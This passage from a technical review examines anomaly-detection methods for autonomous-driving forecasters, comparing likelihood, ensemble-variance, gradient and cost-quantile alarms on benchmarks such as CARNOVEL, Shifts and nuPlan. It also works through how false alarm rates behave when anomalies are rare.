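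Le Lan and Dinh raise a more basic objection in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2021). A change of units shifts every score by the same amount, as the previous section described, but a change of coordinates that stretches some regions more than others can alter the ranking. Suppose a forecast gives equal density to speeds of 2 m/s and 10 m/s. If an engineer expresses the same forecast in terms of braking distance, which grows with the square of speed, a small range of speeds around 10 m/s covers five times as much distance as the same range around 2 m/s. The density of the faster outcome is then a fifth of the slower one's, so the faster outcome looks more anomalous even though the forecast contains the same information.

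Le Lan and Dinh point out that a suitable change of coordinates can even give all outcomes the same density. Neither a better model nor the typicality test removes this dependence on coordinates, so someone has to decide in which coordinates a low density should count as strange. Metres on the road are a reasonable choice for a car's position, but it is much less clear what to choose for the internal features of a neural network.

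Later papers disagree about why the image models failed. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021), Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath blame errors in the learned density. House numbers hardly ever appear among photographs of animals and vehicles, so an accurate model should give them almost no density. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024), Kamkari, Ross and colleagues argue that simple images can have a high density and still contain almost no probability, because the region they occupy has so little volume. They combine the likelihood with an estimate of the local dimension of the data. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), Ren, Liu and colleagues divide the likelihood by that from a background model trained on corrupted inputs, which cancels any effect of the coordinates.

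Both explanations could apply to a motion model. Estimation error seems the greater concern in an unfamiliar scene, because the model has no training data for it. If so, it makes sense to check whether other models trained on the same logs would make the same estimate.

### Measuring disagreement

Filos and colleagues do this with their ensemble. Each of its K models starts from different random parameters and trains on its own random resample of the same data. The variance of a plan's log-likelihood across the models is

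u(y) = Varₖ[ log q(y | x; θₖ) ] = (1/K) Σₖ ( log q(y | x; θₖ) − L̄ )²

Here θₖ stands for the parameters of model k, and L̄ is the average of the K log-likelihoods.

In the previous section's example, the first plan's log-likelihoods (100, 98 and 60) have a variance of about 339, and the second plan's (80, 82 and 79) have a variance of about 1.6. A monitor that used only the average would choose the first plan, but one that used variance would reject it.

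The variance also avoids Le Lan and Dinh's objection. A change of units or coordinates adds the same amount to every model's log-likelihood for a given plan, which leaves the variance unchanged. But the variance doesn't measure how low the log-likelihoods are. If all three models gave a plan a log-likelihood of −200, the variance would be zero. A monitor meant to catch both disagreement between the models and plans that all the models score as unlikely needs the level of the log-likelihoods as well as their variance.

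The variance also depends strongly on how narrow the forecasts are. Suppose three models predict lateral positions of −0.3, 0 and 0.3 metres for a plan that stays at 0. With a spread of 0.1 metres, the squared terms are 4.5, 0 and 4.5, and the variance is 4.5. With a spread of 1 metre, the same disagreement gives a variance of 0.00045, which is 10,000 times smaller. The variance can therefore be close to zero when the forecasts are wide, even if the models disagree by the same distance as models with narrow forecasts.

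### Predicting crashes in CARNOVEL

Filos and colleagues tested the variance on CARNOVEL, a benchmark they built in the driving simulator CARLA. The models learn from the simulator's autopilot in one town, then drive routes with features the town lacks, such as roundabouts, hills and turns that are not right angles.

To test detection, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes for each method in which its vehicle crashed, and recorded the method's score four seconds before impact. The negative log-likelihood of a single deep imitative model did not detect the coming crashes, but the variance across the ensemble did, and they call it a useful detector. Four seconds is a long warning, since a car travelling at 15 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² stops in three seconds.

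The comparison is indirect because each score was tested on crashes of its own planner. The single-model planner searched for plans with a high likelihood, so the plans that led to its crashes had already been selected for high likelihood. Likelihood's failure to mark those plans as bad is therefore unsurprising. The ensemble planner optimised the average or the minimum of the log-likelihoods, which left their variance less constrained. A fairer test would compute both scores for the same plans in the same scenes.

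This also suggests that, in general, the planner should not optimise the quantity that the alarm depends on. Filos and colleagues mention planning methods that penalise the variance directly. Such a planner might drive better, but it would select plans on which the models happen to agree, so the variance would probably become a less reliable alarm.

### New cities and new weather

Results on recorded traffic are much less encouraging. Malinin and colleagues trained models on 388,406 dry scenes from Moscow. Their final test set contains 26,865 similar scenes and 9,939 scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, some with rain, sleet or snow. A detector has to tell the two groups apart. A single deep imitative model reached an AUROC of 51.8%, and five together reached 50.9%. A simpler imitation model reached 52.8% alone and 52.1% in a group of five.

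Malinin and colleagues took the models and the planning method from Filos and colleagues, but they based these results on a score that averages likelihoods rather than on ensemble variance. Each model in the ensemble generates ten trajectories for a car, and every model scores all of them. The monitor averages each trajectory's log-likelihood across the models, then takes the mean of the five highest averages and reverses the sign. This gives an average NLL for the ensemble's own most likely forecasts. Disagreement between the models affects the score only through the choice of trajectories.

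A score like this mostly measures how vague the forecast is. It will be high at a familiar junction where a car may turn either way, and low on an unfamiliar but straight road. Malinin and colleagues suggest much the same explanation, that data uncertainty is substantial in all the scenes.

They did try a version that takes disagreement into account. It subtracts the standard deviation from the mean at both averaging steps, so a trajectory on which the models disagree counts as less certain. With three or five models, this gave 50.9% to 51.4%. The best result for any of their ensembles on the final test set was 54.5%, from one that also switched off random parts of each network to create more variety. These scores still mix disagreement with the average level, and if that level varies a lot between ordinary scenes, it can hide the disagreement. Variance alone could have done better or worse.

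In the same paper, Malinin and colleagues also trained ensembles of ten models to forecast weather and computed several uncertainty scores from the same predictions. Total uncertainty about the temperature detected unfamiliar climates and seasons with an AUROC of 66.0%. The variance of the models' mean predictions, which measures only their disagreement, reached 78.3%. However, total uncertainty was slightly better at finding predictions with large errors. Weather data are very different from traffic data, but this pattern is what one would expect from the distinction between data uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty.

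### Why the ensemble tests disagree

The difference between the scores probably partly explains why ensembles looked useful in CARNOVEL and near chance on Shifts, but the labels matter at least as much. In CARNOVEL, an anomaly is a scene about to end in a crash, whereas in Shifts it is any scene from another city or in bad weather, even one the model handles correctly. A monitor that correctly raises no alarm in such a scene is therefore scored as having missed an anomaly.

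The shift made the forecasts moderately worse. The five-model version of the simpler imitation model had an average weighted position error of 1.03 metres on Moscow scenes and 1.30 metres on the shifted ones. Performance fell far more on the simulated roundabouts.

Malinin and colleagues also made the Moscow scenes harder than average. They drew the dataset from a much larger collection and favoured scenes in which the fleet's existing prediction system had made mistakes. This makes sense for a benchmark, because most driving is uneventful, but it means the "normal" group contains many situations that are hard to predict for reasons other than unfamiliarity. This narrows the gap between normal and unfamiliar scenes that a detector could use.

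Finally, the two sets of models learned from very different drivers. The CARLA autopilot follows fixed rules, and Filos and colleagues recorded it without adding noise to its steering or pedals. Models that imitate it can make very narrow forecasts, so even a small disagreement produces a large variance. Human drivers in Moscow are less predictable, so a good model has to make wider forecasts, which by the arithmetic above could make the variance much smaller. This explanation is plausible but untested, and one could check it by adding noise to the simulated expert and seeing whether the variance still works as an alarm.

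The Shifts results contain one hopeful sign for outcome likelihood. Malinin and colleagues report the NLL of the motion that actually followed, computed with a fixed spread of one metre. For the five-model version of the simpler imitation model, it averaged 57.8 on Moscow scenes and 95.0 on shifted ones. A few very bad forecasts could account for much of this gap, so the averages show little about how well the two groups separate. But they suggest that the five seconds after a forecast contain information about unfamiliarity that the forecast lacks.

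### Density in a learned feature space

A monitor can also estimate the missing term, −log p(x), which measures how rare the scene is. Raw scene descriptions are too large and varied for this, so researchers usually estimate the density of features that a network extracts from them.

*Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories for Automated Driving* (Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to observed motion. It introduces MAAD, a dataset of human players driving two cars on a simulated two-lane highway. MAAD has 113 normal scenes and 33 abnormal ones, three for each of 11 types of anomaly, such as skidding, tailgating and driving the wrong way. The researchers used 80 of the normal scenes for training and the remaining 66 scenes for testing.

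The method first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few features and reconstructs the input from them. The input is the motion of both cars over 1.5 seconds. Kernel density estimation then places a small bell curve on the features of every training example and adds the curves up. A new example counts as anomalous if its features fall where the sum is low. The score for each moment is that of the most anomalous car.

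This approach averaged an AUROC of 86.3% over ten training runs. A much simpler baseline reached 83.1% by taking a car's velocity from its first two positions and measuring how far the car departs from a constant-velocity path. Most of the performance on this dataset therefore comes from abnormal drivers steering and braking more than normal ones.

The density method has a clearer advantage at high detection rates. When both methods catch 95% of the anomalous moments, its false positive rate is 50%, compared with 75% for the constant-velocity baseline. But despite the method's respectable AUROC, an alarm that fires in half of normal moments is useless for emergency control.

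Scores were 99.7% for skidding and 98.2% for leaving the road, but only 73.2% for wrong-way driving. A wrong-way driver can hold a steady speed and a straight line, and the network lacks the most important evidence because it receives each car's displacement from one moment to the next but not its position on the road. For cases where one car obstructs another by braking hard, the constant-velocity baseline scored 98.1% and the density method 81.6%. In one normal scene, the density method's anomaly score rose when a player weaved slightly, because the training data contained few examples of this.

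Two details of the test favour the detectors. First, the evaluation ignores the frames that annotators marked as the transition from normal to abnormal driving, where an early alarm would be most valuable. Second, the training data consists of 80 scenes on a single stretch of simulated highway, so it covers very little of what drivers normally do. In real traffic, harmless but unusual behaviour would fall far more often into parts of the feature space that the training data leaves empty.

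Some of the same researchers later used real data in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023), which adds a density estimate to an existing forecaster. The forecaster's encoder summarises each road user and its surroundings in 128 features. A latent Gaussian mixture of six bell curves describes how these features are distributed in the Moscow data. The monitor uses the NLL of the features under this mixture, not the predicted trajectories.

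On Shifts, the latent mixture gave an AUROC of 56.8%. With the same forecaster, the NLL of the predicted distribution gave 50.3% and the averaging method of Malinin and colleagues gave 54.6%. The latent mixture was the best of the methods tested, but it still rated a random Moscow scene as less familiar than a random shifted one 43% of the time. The researchers also chose the number of bell curves by AUROC on a development set that included shifted scenes, an advantage that a monitor for unknown anomalies would not have.

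One likely reason for the weak result is that the encoder was trained to forecast, not to recognise cities. It can discard any information that did not help it predict cars in Moscow, including whatever makes Tel Aviv different, so two very different scenes can have nearly the same features. Le Lan and Dinh's argument also applies fully here, because the coordinates of the feature space are a by-product of training.

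The same paper also compares how well each score predicts the size of the forecast error, which may matter more to a safety engineer. The test discards the cases with the highest scores step by step and tracks the average error of those that remain. The area under the resulting curve is 0.536 metres for random guessing and 0.190 for a perfect score. The NLL of the predicted distribution achieved 0.244, close to the 0.232 of a network trained specifically to predict errors. The latent mixture achieved only 0.440.

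The score that detected new cities no better than chance was therefore good at finding unreliable forecasts, while the best detector of new cities was poor at finding them. If the alarm is meant to prevent the vehicle from acting on bad forecasts, AUROC for detecting changes in city and weather may be the wrong metric to optimise. Unfamiliarity still matters when the error predictor has to extrapolate, so an assessor should ask how well a score detects both unfamiliar conditions and unreliable forecasts.

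### The gradient score

The highest published figure among these methods on Shifts comes from De Vita and colleagues and their forecasts of past motion. They keep the encoder of Wiederer and colleagues fixed and train a new decoder to forecast the last 13 observed positions of a car from the first 12. The monitor does not use the NLL of this forecast itself as the score. It uses

S = ‖ ∂L / ∂h ‖

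where L is the NLL, h is the list of features that enter the last layer of the decoder, and the bars denote the length of the gradient vector. The score measures how quickly the NLL would change if the features changed slightly.

The gradient can differ between cases with the same NLL. A simple example is a forecast of one coordinate, with the gradient taken with respect to the predicted position and spread instead of the features. With a spread of 0.3 metres and a miss of 0.6 metres, the NLL is about 1.7 and the gradient has a length of about 12. With a spread of 1.5 metres and a miss of 1.3 metres, the NLL is also about 1.7, but the gradient has a length of 0.6. The gradient is therefore much larger for a confident miss than for an uncertain one with the same NLL. One would expect confident misses from a model that extrapolates badly, which may be why the gradient helps.

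The table gives the AUROC of each score on the final Shifts test set.

| Score | Source | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average NLL of best forecasts, simpler imitation model, 1 / 5 models | Malinin and colleagues | 52.8% / 52.1% |
| Average NLL of best forecasts, deep imitative model, 1 / 5 models | Malinin and colleagues | 51.8% / 50.9% |
| NLL of the predicted distribution | Wiederer and colleagues | 50.3% |
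| NLL of the features (latent mixture) | Wiederer and colleagues | 56.8% |
| NLL of the recent past | De Vita and colleagues | 51.0% |
| Gradient of that NLL | De Vita and colleagues | 71.0% |

The last two rows use the same decoder and forecasts, so the improvement from 51% to 71% comes entirely from taking the gradient. The NLL of the recent past is a form of outcome likelihood, computed on motion the ego vehicle has already observed, and it performed at chance. Anyone who proposes to detect new cities or weather with a plain likelihood has to explain why it would work better.

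An AUROC of 71% is still modest. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves with equal spread, a threshold with an FPR of 5% would catch about 19% of the shifted scenes, compared with about 8% for the latent mixture and 5% for guessing.

The gradient score also depends on what the gradient is taken with respect to, and an engineer building a monitor for unknown anomalies would have to choose this without testing the options on those anomalies. When De Vita and colleagues used the encoder's output instead of the last layer's input, the AUROC fell to 60.2%. When they used all parameters, it fell to 58.7%.

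De Vita and colleagues also ran a test on Argoverse, a public collection of recorded traffic. They removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data and then tried to detect them. The AUROC was between 70% and 79%, better than the baselines. Yet the missing manoeuvres often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the opposite of what happened on Shifts. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training did not converge properly after they had removed so much data. Since the AUROC was still above 50%, they presumably reversed the score and treated smaller gradients as the sign of an unfamiliar manoeuvre. This raises a more serious doubt about using the score in a vehicle, where the direction that signals danger must be set beforehand.

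De Vita and colleagues used a simulator called Highway, where a policy trained by reinforcement learning drove through merges, intersections and roundabouts. They trained the decoder on 10,000 episodes without collisions. For each task, they tested on 1,000 safe episodes and 1,000 that ended in a collision, taking the score one second before impact. The gradient score reached 99.9% for merges, 96.1% for intersections and 95.8% for roundabouts. An autoencoder, which scores how badly it reconstructs the motion, did equally well on merges but reached only 64.3% for intersections and 85.1% for roundabouts. Computing the gradient score took three to four milliseconds, fast enough to run at every planning step.

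A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 2.5 seconds and 25 metres to stop, so an alarm one second before a collision with a stationary obstacle would reduce the severity of the collision but not prevent it. A simple estimate of the time to collision might also give a clear warning by then, but the comparison did not include such an estimate. Because the training episodes contained no collisions, the seconds before a crash were both unfamiliar and dangerous, and the test cannot separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of danger.

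## Separating dangerous surprises from harmless ones

A likelihood score does not measure whether an unexpected movement endangers the ego vehicle. In the earlier lateral-offset example, the narrow forecast with a spread of 0.3 metres gives the same NLL whether the other car moves 1.5 metres into the ego lane or 1.5 metres away from it. Only the move into the ego lane requires action, but no NLL threshold can separate the two movements.

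Farid and colleagues call a prediction failure task-relevant if it harms the ego vehicle's plan. They detect such failures by measuring how much worse a movement made the plan, regardless of how unlikely the movement was.

### Ranking costs instead of likelihoods

Many planners choose a path by minimising a cost, a number that is higher for worse or less safe outcomes. The planner in this study calculates this cost by adding seven terms, which cover time to collision, distance to other road users, progress towards the goal, deviation from a reference path, speed, comfort and reversing.

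The forecaster samples M trajectories for each road user, and the cost function turns them into M predicted costs for each future time step. When each time step arrives, the monitor computes the cost again from the observed positions. It fires if no more than n of the M predicted costs are higher than the observed cost.

Suppose the ego vehicle is 2 metres to the side of the other car, and the cost is 1 divided by the gap in metres. With the narrow forecast and 59 samples, the highest predicted cost would typically be about 0.76. If the other car moves 1.5 metres towards the ego vehicle, the gap shrinks to 0.5 metres and the cost rises to 2, so the monitor fires even with n = 0. If it moves 1.5 metres away instead, the cost falls to about 0.29, which is lower than the cost of nearly every sample, and the monitor does not fire.

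The monitor can still miss a dangerous surprise when the forecast is vague. If the spread is 1.5 metres, about nine of the 59 samples bring the car closer than it actually came, so with n = 0 the monitor raises no alarm. It also raises no alarm when the forecaster correctly predicts a dangerous movement, such as a signalled merge into a gap that is too short, because the predicted costs are then high too. The planner has to handle those dangers.

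The extra computation is small because the planner needs the sampled trajectories and their costs anyway. The comparison itself took less than 0.1 milliseconds.

### What the bounds guarantee

Farid and colleagues define an anomaly as an observed cost in the top share p of the predicted cost distribution. The monitor does not know exactly where this top share begins, because it has only M samples. Their theorem bounds the resulting errors:

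FPR ≤ Σ (i = 0 to n) C(M, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ⁱ

FNR ≤ Σ (i = n + 1 to M) C(M, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ⁱ

Here C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of M. With p = 5% and n = 0, the FPR bound is 0.95ᴹ, the probability that no sample lands in the top 5%. It first falls below 5% at 59 samples, where the FPR bound is 4.8% and the FNR bound is 95.2%.

The two bounds always sum to one because the FPR bound is the probability that at most n samples lie above the cut-off, and the FNR bound is the probability that more than n do. A false alarm requires the first event, since an observed cost below the cut-off must still match or exceed M − n samples. A miss requires the second, since an observed cost above the cut-off must match or exceed fewer than M − n samples. Raising n to 6 with the same 59 samples lowers the FNR bound to 2.7% and raises the FPR bound to 97.3%.

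An FNR bound of 95% applies to an observed cost right at the cut-off, and the monitor would miss more extreme costs less often. With n = 0 and 59 samples, it would miss a cost at the 99th percentile of the predicted distribution about 45% of the time and one at the 99.9th percentile about 6% of the time. It would never miss a cost higher than any in that distribution.

Farid and colleagues also interpret the FPR bound to mean that an alarm is correct with a probability of at least one minus the bound. This does not follow, because the theorem holds the observed cost fixed and varies only the samples. If observed costs always fell at the top 6%, just below the cut-off, the alarm would fire 2.6% of the time and all of those alarms would be false.

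The bounds also apply only to a single check, but the monitor checks every road user at every time step. Even with a perfect forecast, the observed cost would exceed all 59 samples in one check out of 60. With five road users and four time steps, the chance of at least one alarm would be 29% if the checks were independent, but they are not, so the true figure is probably lower.

The most important limitation is that "the top 5%" refers to the predicted distribution. If the forecasts are wrong, the monitor can satisfy the theorem and still trigger emergency control during ordinary driving or miss a real danger.

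### The nuPlan experiment

Farid and colleagues tested the monitor on 260 scenarios from nuPlan, a driving dataset and simulator in which other road users can react to the ego vehicle. The scenarios contain 2,568 prediction horizons, each a short stretch of driving covered by one forecast. The researchers labelled each horizon from plots of predicted and actual trajectories, without using costs or likelihoods, and marked 3.5% (about 90) as harmful failures. In one of these, the model predicted that other road users would slow down or stop, but they came very close to the ego vehicle.

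The comparison covered five other alarms, including the likelihood alarm described earlier. The time-to-collision alarm assumes that everyone keeps their current speed and heading. The reachability alarm checks whether another road user could cause a collision by acting as an adversary within set limits on steering and acceleration. The other two alarms are degradation tests, which use the same cost as the quantile test but compare it with the predictions over several time steps.

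| Alarm | AUROC | FPR | FNR | Flagged in human driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost quantile | 94.6% | 8.4% | 7.9% | 5.4–6.4% |
| Partial degradation test | 93.2% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Uniform degradation test | 91.2% | 10.6% | 11.5% | 5.4% |
| Time to collision | 86.4% | 17.3% | 13.7% | 17.4% |
| Reachability | 86.2% | 23.7% | 7.2% | 8.8% |
| Likelihood | 69.3% | 45.9% | 24.5% | 58.5% |

Farid and colleagues chose each alarm's best operating point on the same data they used to calculate its FPR and FNR, so these rates are somewhat optimistic. The cost-quantile test missed harmful failures in about 7 horizons and raised false alarms in about 210. The likelihood alarm missed harmful failures in about 22 horizons and raised false alarms in more than 1,100.

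All three cost-based tests scored above 90%, so most of the improvement over likelihood seems to come from using cost rather than from the quantile method. The 90 harmful failures are too few to show which of the three is best. The quantile test and the partial degradation test differ in FNR by only about two horizons.

The likelihood alarm did badly even though it considered only road users within 10 metres, which excludes many irrelevant surprises. Because it used the raw density, vague forecasts could also set it off. Residual information, one of the surprise measures above, might have done better, but the comparison did not include it. The labels also favour the cost tests, because they mark the kind of failure those tests were designed to find.

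Time to collision, which needs no learned model, beat likelihood by 17 percentage points. An engineer who proposes a likelihood alarm for emergency braking should therefore show that it adds something to this simpler measure. The reachability alarm missed few failures but fired in nearly a quarter of harmless cases, because a car in the next lane could almost always cause a collision if its driver wanted to.

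Farid and colleagues also calibrated the cost-quantile test from the theorem alone, without any driving data. When they set the FPR bound below 5%, the measured FPR was 3.4% and the FNR 28.8%. When they set the FNR bound below 5% instead, the measured FNR was 13.9%. They attribute this to a mismatch between the top 5% of predicted costs and what the labeller considered harmful. The best operating point corresponded to roughly the top 35%. The theorem gave a usable starting point, but deciding which costs should count as anomalous still required a comparison with human judgement.

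Missed failures tended to involve wrong forecasts with a wide spread, and false alarms tended to involve very close road users and narrow forecasts, which fits the earlier example.

### Alarms during ordinary human driving

The last column of the table comes from a different test, on 527 scenarios from the nuPlan and nuScenes datasets. Humans drove the ego vehicle and had no collisions. The likelihood alarm flagged 58.5% of the 3,890 prediction horizons, while the cost-based tests flagged about 5% to 6%.

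The likelihood figure depends heavily on the threshold, a density of 0.05. If positions are in metres, a bell curve with a standard deviation above 1.8 metres in each direction has a density below 0.05 even at its centre, so the alarm fires whatever the car does. The AUROC is a fairer basis for comparison because it doesn't depend on a single threshold.

An alarm rate of 5% is still far too high for emergency braking, particularly if harmful failures are much rarer on the road than in the nuPlan test, but it may suit a milder response. In a separate experiment, Farid and colleagues used the detector to decide when to replan, treating the top 25% of predicted costs as anomalies. The detector triggered replanning every 3.6 to 5.2 seconds on average, depending on the type of scene.

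### When the cost forecasts are wrong

*Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) later showed the weakness in the guarantee clearly. The researchers trained a forecaster on nuScenes and ran it with a planner in 96 simulated 20-second scenarios, where the other cars behaved differently from those in the training data. The forecaster's average position error rose from 0.37 to more than 0.6, and the cost-quantile test flagged all 96 scenarios.

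Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the change in driving behaviour made the predicted costs very different from the observed ones. The length of the scenarios may also have contributed, if one alarm was enough to flag 20 seconds of driving. In either case, a vehicle that brakes on such an alarm would hardly be able to drive. The alarm no longer singled out the dangerous scenes, although firing was arguably correct because the forecasts were unreliable.

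Their alternative is regret, which compares what the ego vehicle did with the best it could have done had it known how everyone else would move. They express this as a difference between two plan likelihoods, both computed with the actual movements of the other road users:

regret = max P(plan | what others did) − P(executed plan | what others did)

In one scenario, the model predicted that a stopped truck would accelerate, and the ego vehicle changed lanes and collided. In another, the ego vehicle swerved aggressively to avoid traffic at an intersection. The plain difference in reward (the negative of cost) was nearly the same in both, at 11.4 for the collision and 11.7 for the swerve, but the likelihood version was 0.56 for the collision and 0.34 for the swerve.

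Regret does not rely on the predicted costs, but the monitor can compute it only after the other road users have moved. Nakamura and colleagues used it to select training data from recorded drives and left online monitoring to future work. Their results also support judging prediction errors by their relevance to the driving task. The scenarios with the largest position errors overlapped by only 35% with those selected using regret, partly because the forecaster repeatedly made large errors on cars too far away to matter.

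### Do anomaly scores track physical risk?

Another way to test whether surprise indicates danger is to compare anomaly scores with established safety measures. Lyu, Fu and Bayen (2026) did this in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models*, using 28,982 five-second scenes from a California freeway. They trained a model to forecast the motion of up to seven cars and scored each scene by its largest prediction error. This score is related to outcome likelihood but ignores the forecast's spread.

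The rank correlation between the score and the shortest time to collision was −0.235, where −1 would mean that the most anomalous scenes always had the shortest times. The score's correlation with harsh closing, a measure of how sharply cars approach each other, was 0.312. Lyu and colleagues call these correlations moderate, but squaring them suggests that the rankings share only about 6% and 10% of their variation. The correlations were much weaker, at −0.085 and 0.088, when the score averaged the errors over the scene, which supports using the worst error instead.

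Agreement with time to collision was better among the most extreme scenes. Of the 2,832 scenes that the method flagged, 68% also had a time to collision below 1.5 seconds. But the method did not flag 45% of the 3,507 scenes below that limit, so the score would be a poor replacement for time to collision.

Time to collision and a second baseline built on physical features both failed to flag 388 of the anomalous scenes. In one of them, a car drifted sideways and the driver behind braked abruptly. This suggests that prediction errors can reveal risks that a simple rule misses, but nobody labelled the 388 scenes by how dangerous they were. Time to collision is also an imperfect measure of risk. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that it assumes constant velocity, and that such measures may not consistently reflect how risk develops in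 complex interactions.

Unfamiliarity can be an even worse predictor of the planner's own failures. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) studied a planner that turns camera images directly into a path. They counted a failure when the path deviated from the human driver's by more than 2 metres on average, or would have caused a collision that the human avoided. The density of the planner's image features predicted these failures with an AUROC of 50.0%, the level of chance, and the density of its bird's-eye-view features reached 52.6%.

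A small network trained on labelled failures scored 90.0% using only the ego vehicle's motion, the planned path and the driving command. Most of that score probably comes from predicting disagreement with the human driver, which is often harmless. When Advani and colleagues trained the same kind of network to predict whether the planned path would pass within a metre of another road user, it scored only 70.3%.

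### What likelihood can still contribute

A cost test can detect only the dangers that its cost function includes. The flooded road in the Waymo recall would not have raised a cost based on speed, comfort and distance to other road users. A cost function can also contain errors. As printed, Farid and colleagues' formula for the distance term gives the maximum cost to any car moving at exactly the ego vehicle's velocity, however far away it is. This may be a misprint, but an assessor should check such formulas before relying on an alarm that uses them.

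A cost test may also fail to respond to an unfamiliar scene until the cost rises, when there may be little time left. For example, a car weaving two lanes away adds almost nothing to the planner's cost, yet it is a reason to keep a distance. *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?* (Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig, 2023) found some evidence that human drivers respond to such cues. It compared two models fitted to recorded lane changes, one of which gave more weight to a possible collision with a car that a forecaster had recently predicted badly. On seven test sets with 163 lane changes in total, this model matched the human trajectories 1% to 14% more closely than the other. In a simulated example, it delayed the lane change and stayed further from a zigzagging car. The improvements are small compared with the variation between drivers, but they appeared in all seven sets.

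Nakamura and colleagues likewise suggest adding an anomaly detector to their regret measure, because the regret estimates may be poor in situations far outside the training data. None of these studies shows how many harmful failures a likelihood score would catch that a cost test misses. Farid and colleagues combined several alarms but did not include likelihood in the combinations.

A single rule can also combine likelihood and cost. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues cite a 1980 definition of a traffic conflict that requires both an unusual action and a resulting danger to another road user. A monitor built on this definition would reserve emergency braking for surprises that also raise the cost, and respond to a low likelihood alone by slowing slightly or leaving a larger gap. If a scene is so unfamiliar that the cost estimate is unreliable, however, waiting for the cost to rise would defeat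 the purpose of the likelihood score.

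## Setting an alarm threshold when anomalies are rare

A monitor needs an alarm threshold whether it scores likelihood, cost or both. Low error rates at that threshold do not guarantee that its alarms are worth acting on, because normal driving is so much more common than anomalies that even a small false positive rate can make nearly every alarm false.

### The share of alarms that are real

Let π be the share of decisions in which an anomaly is present. The alarm fires correctly in a share π(1 − FNR) of all decisions and falsely in a share (1 − π)FPR. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is real is

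P(anomaly | alarm) = π(1 − FNR) / [ π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)FPR ]

In the nuPlan test, π was 3.5%. The likelihood alarm had an FPR of 45.9% and an FNR of 24.5%, so it fired correctly in 2.6% of cases and falsely in 44.3%. About 6% of its alarms were therefore real. The cost-quantile test fired correctly in 3.2% of cases and falsely in 8.1%, so about 28% of its alarms were real.

An alarm multiplies the odds of an anomaly by (1 − FNR)/FPR, which is about 11 for the cost test and 1.6 for the likelihood alarm. The table applies both monitors' error rates to rarer anomalies.

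| Frequency of anomalies | False alarms per real one, likelihood | False alarms per real one, cost quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 17 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 610 | 91 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 61,000 | 9,100 |

The last frequency is a hypothetical example. At that frequency, the cost test would need an FPR of about 9 in a million, with its FNR unchanged, for half of all alarms to be real.

Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces the warning about it in computer security to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting network intruders. Erbacher argues that researchers still lack a clear idea of how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be.

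Farid and colleagues set the nuPlan operating points by choosing the threshold that maximised the difference between the detection rate and the FPR. This criterion weights a percentage point of FPR the same as a percentage point of FNR, although the test contained about 28 normal cases for every harmful one.

### How often rare scenarios occur

The best published figure for rare scenarios is about 0.03% of miles driven, from Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). *WOD-E2E* used an automated search of 6,391,012 miles of recent driving logs to find scenarios such as debris on the road, complex construction zones and cut-ins. The search selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept 30% of those.

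If the share of driving time is similar and each scenario lasts 20 seconds, the length of a clip in the dataset, a vehicle encounters one about every 18 hours. At one decision per second, that is one scenario per 67,000 decisions, the same order of magnitude as the illustrative figure above. But many of these scenarios need only careful driving, so those that require emergency control are presumably rarer. The reviewers also saw only what the search selected, so the figure leaves out any rare scenario the search missed.

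Other definitions of "rare" give very different frequencies. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces a dataset of rare scenarios, defined partly as types of scene outside the most common 80% in nuScenes. Since 88% of the nuScenes scenarios take place in daylight, night driving counts as rare at 12%, which is 400 times the Waymo figure. A published frequency can be combined with the FNR in Bayes' rule only if both refer to the same kind of event.

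Large collections of dangerous events often don't give the frequency of those events. *A knowledge-augmented dataset of high-risk driving scenarios with LLM annotations* (2026) gathers 31,398 events from 20 sources, including 1,036 in its most extreme category. The number of events from each source depends on how much driving it recorded as well as how dangerous that driving was. According to the dataset's description, such events are especially rare in recordings from automated vehicles.

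### False alarms per hour

An FPR is easier to judge when converted to driving time. At one decision per second, an FPR of 8.4% means about 300 false alarms an hour. Traffic changes little from one second to the next, so many of these alarms would belong to the same episode. Even with ten alarms per episode, the vehicle would react without cause about 30 times an hour.

One false alarm per 1,000 hours requires an FPR of 1 in 3.6 million. Even that may be too many false alarms for a large operator. Bogdoll (2025), in *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, points out that events which are rare for one driver become frequent across a fleet running the same software. The same is true of false alarms. If 3,791 vehicles, the number in the Waymo recall described earlier, were all driving at once, they would produce almost four false alarms per hour.

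A stricter threshold lowers the FPR but misses more anomalies. Farid and colleagues tried an alarm that fires only when four of their detectors agree. It had an FPR of 1.5%, which still means 54 false alarms an hour, and an FNR of 61.6%. If the scores of normal and harmful cases followed bell curves with equal spread that matched the cost test's error rates, the test would catch only about 1% of harmful failures at an FPR of 3 in 10 million. Real scores may not follow bell curves that far into the tail, but a single score would have to separate the two groups far better than this to trigger hard braking on its own. Requiring evidence from several successive forecasts can ease the trade-off.

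### What AUROC hides

AUROC measures how often a test rates a random anomaly as more anomalous than a random normal case, so it doesn't depend on how common anomalies are. The cost test's AUROC of 94.6% would be the same whether anomalies made up 3.5% of cases or one in 100,000.

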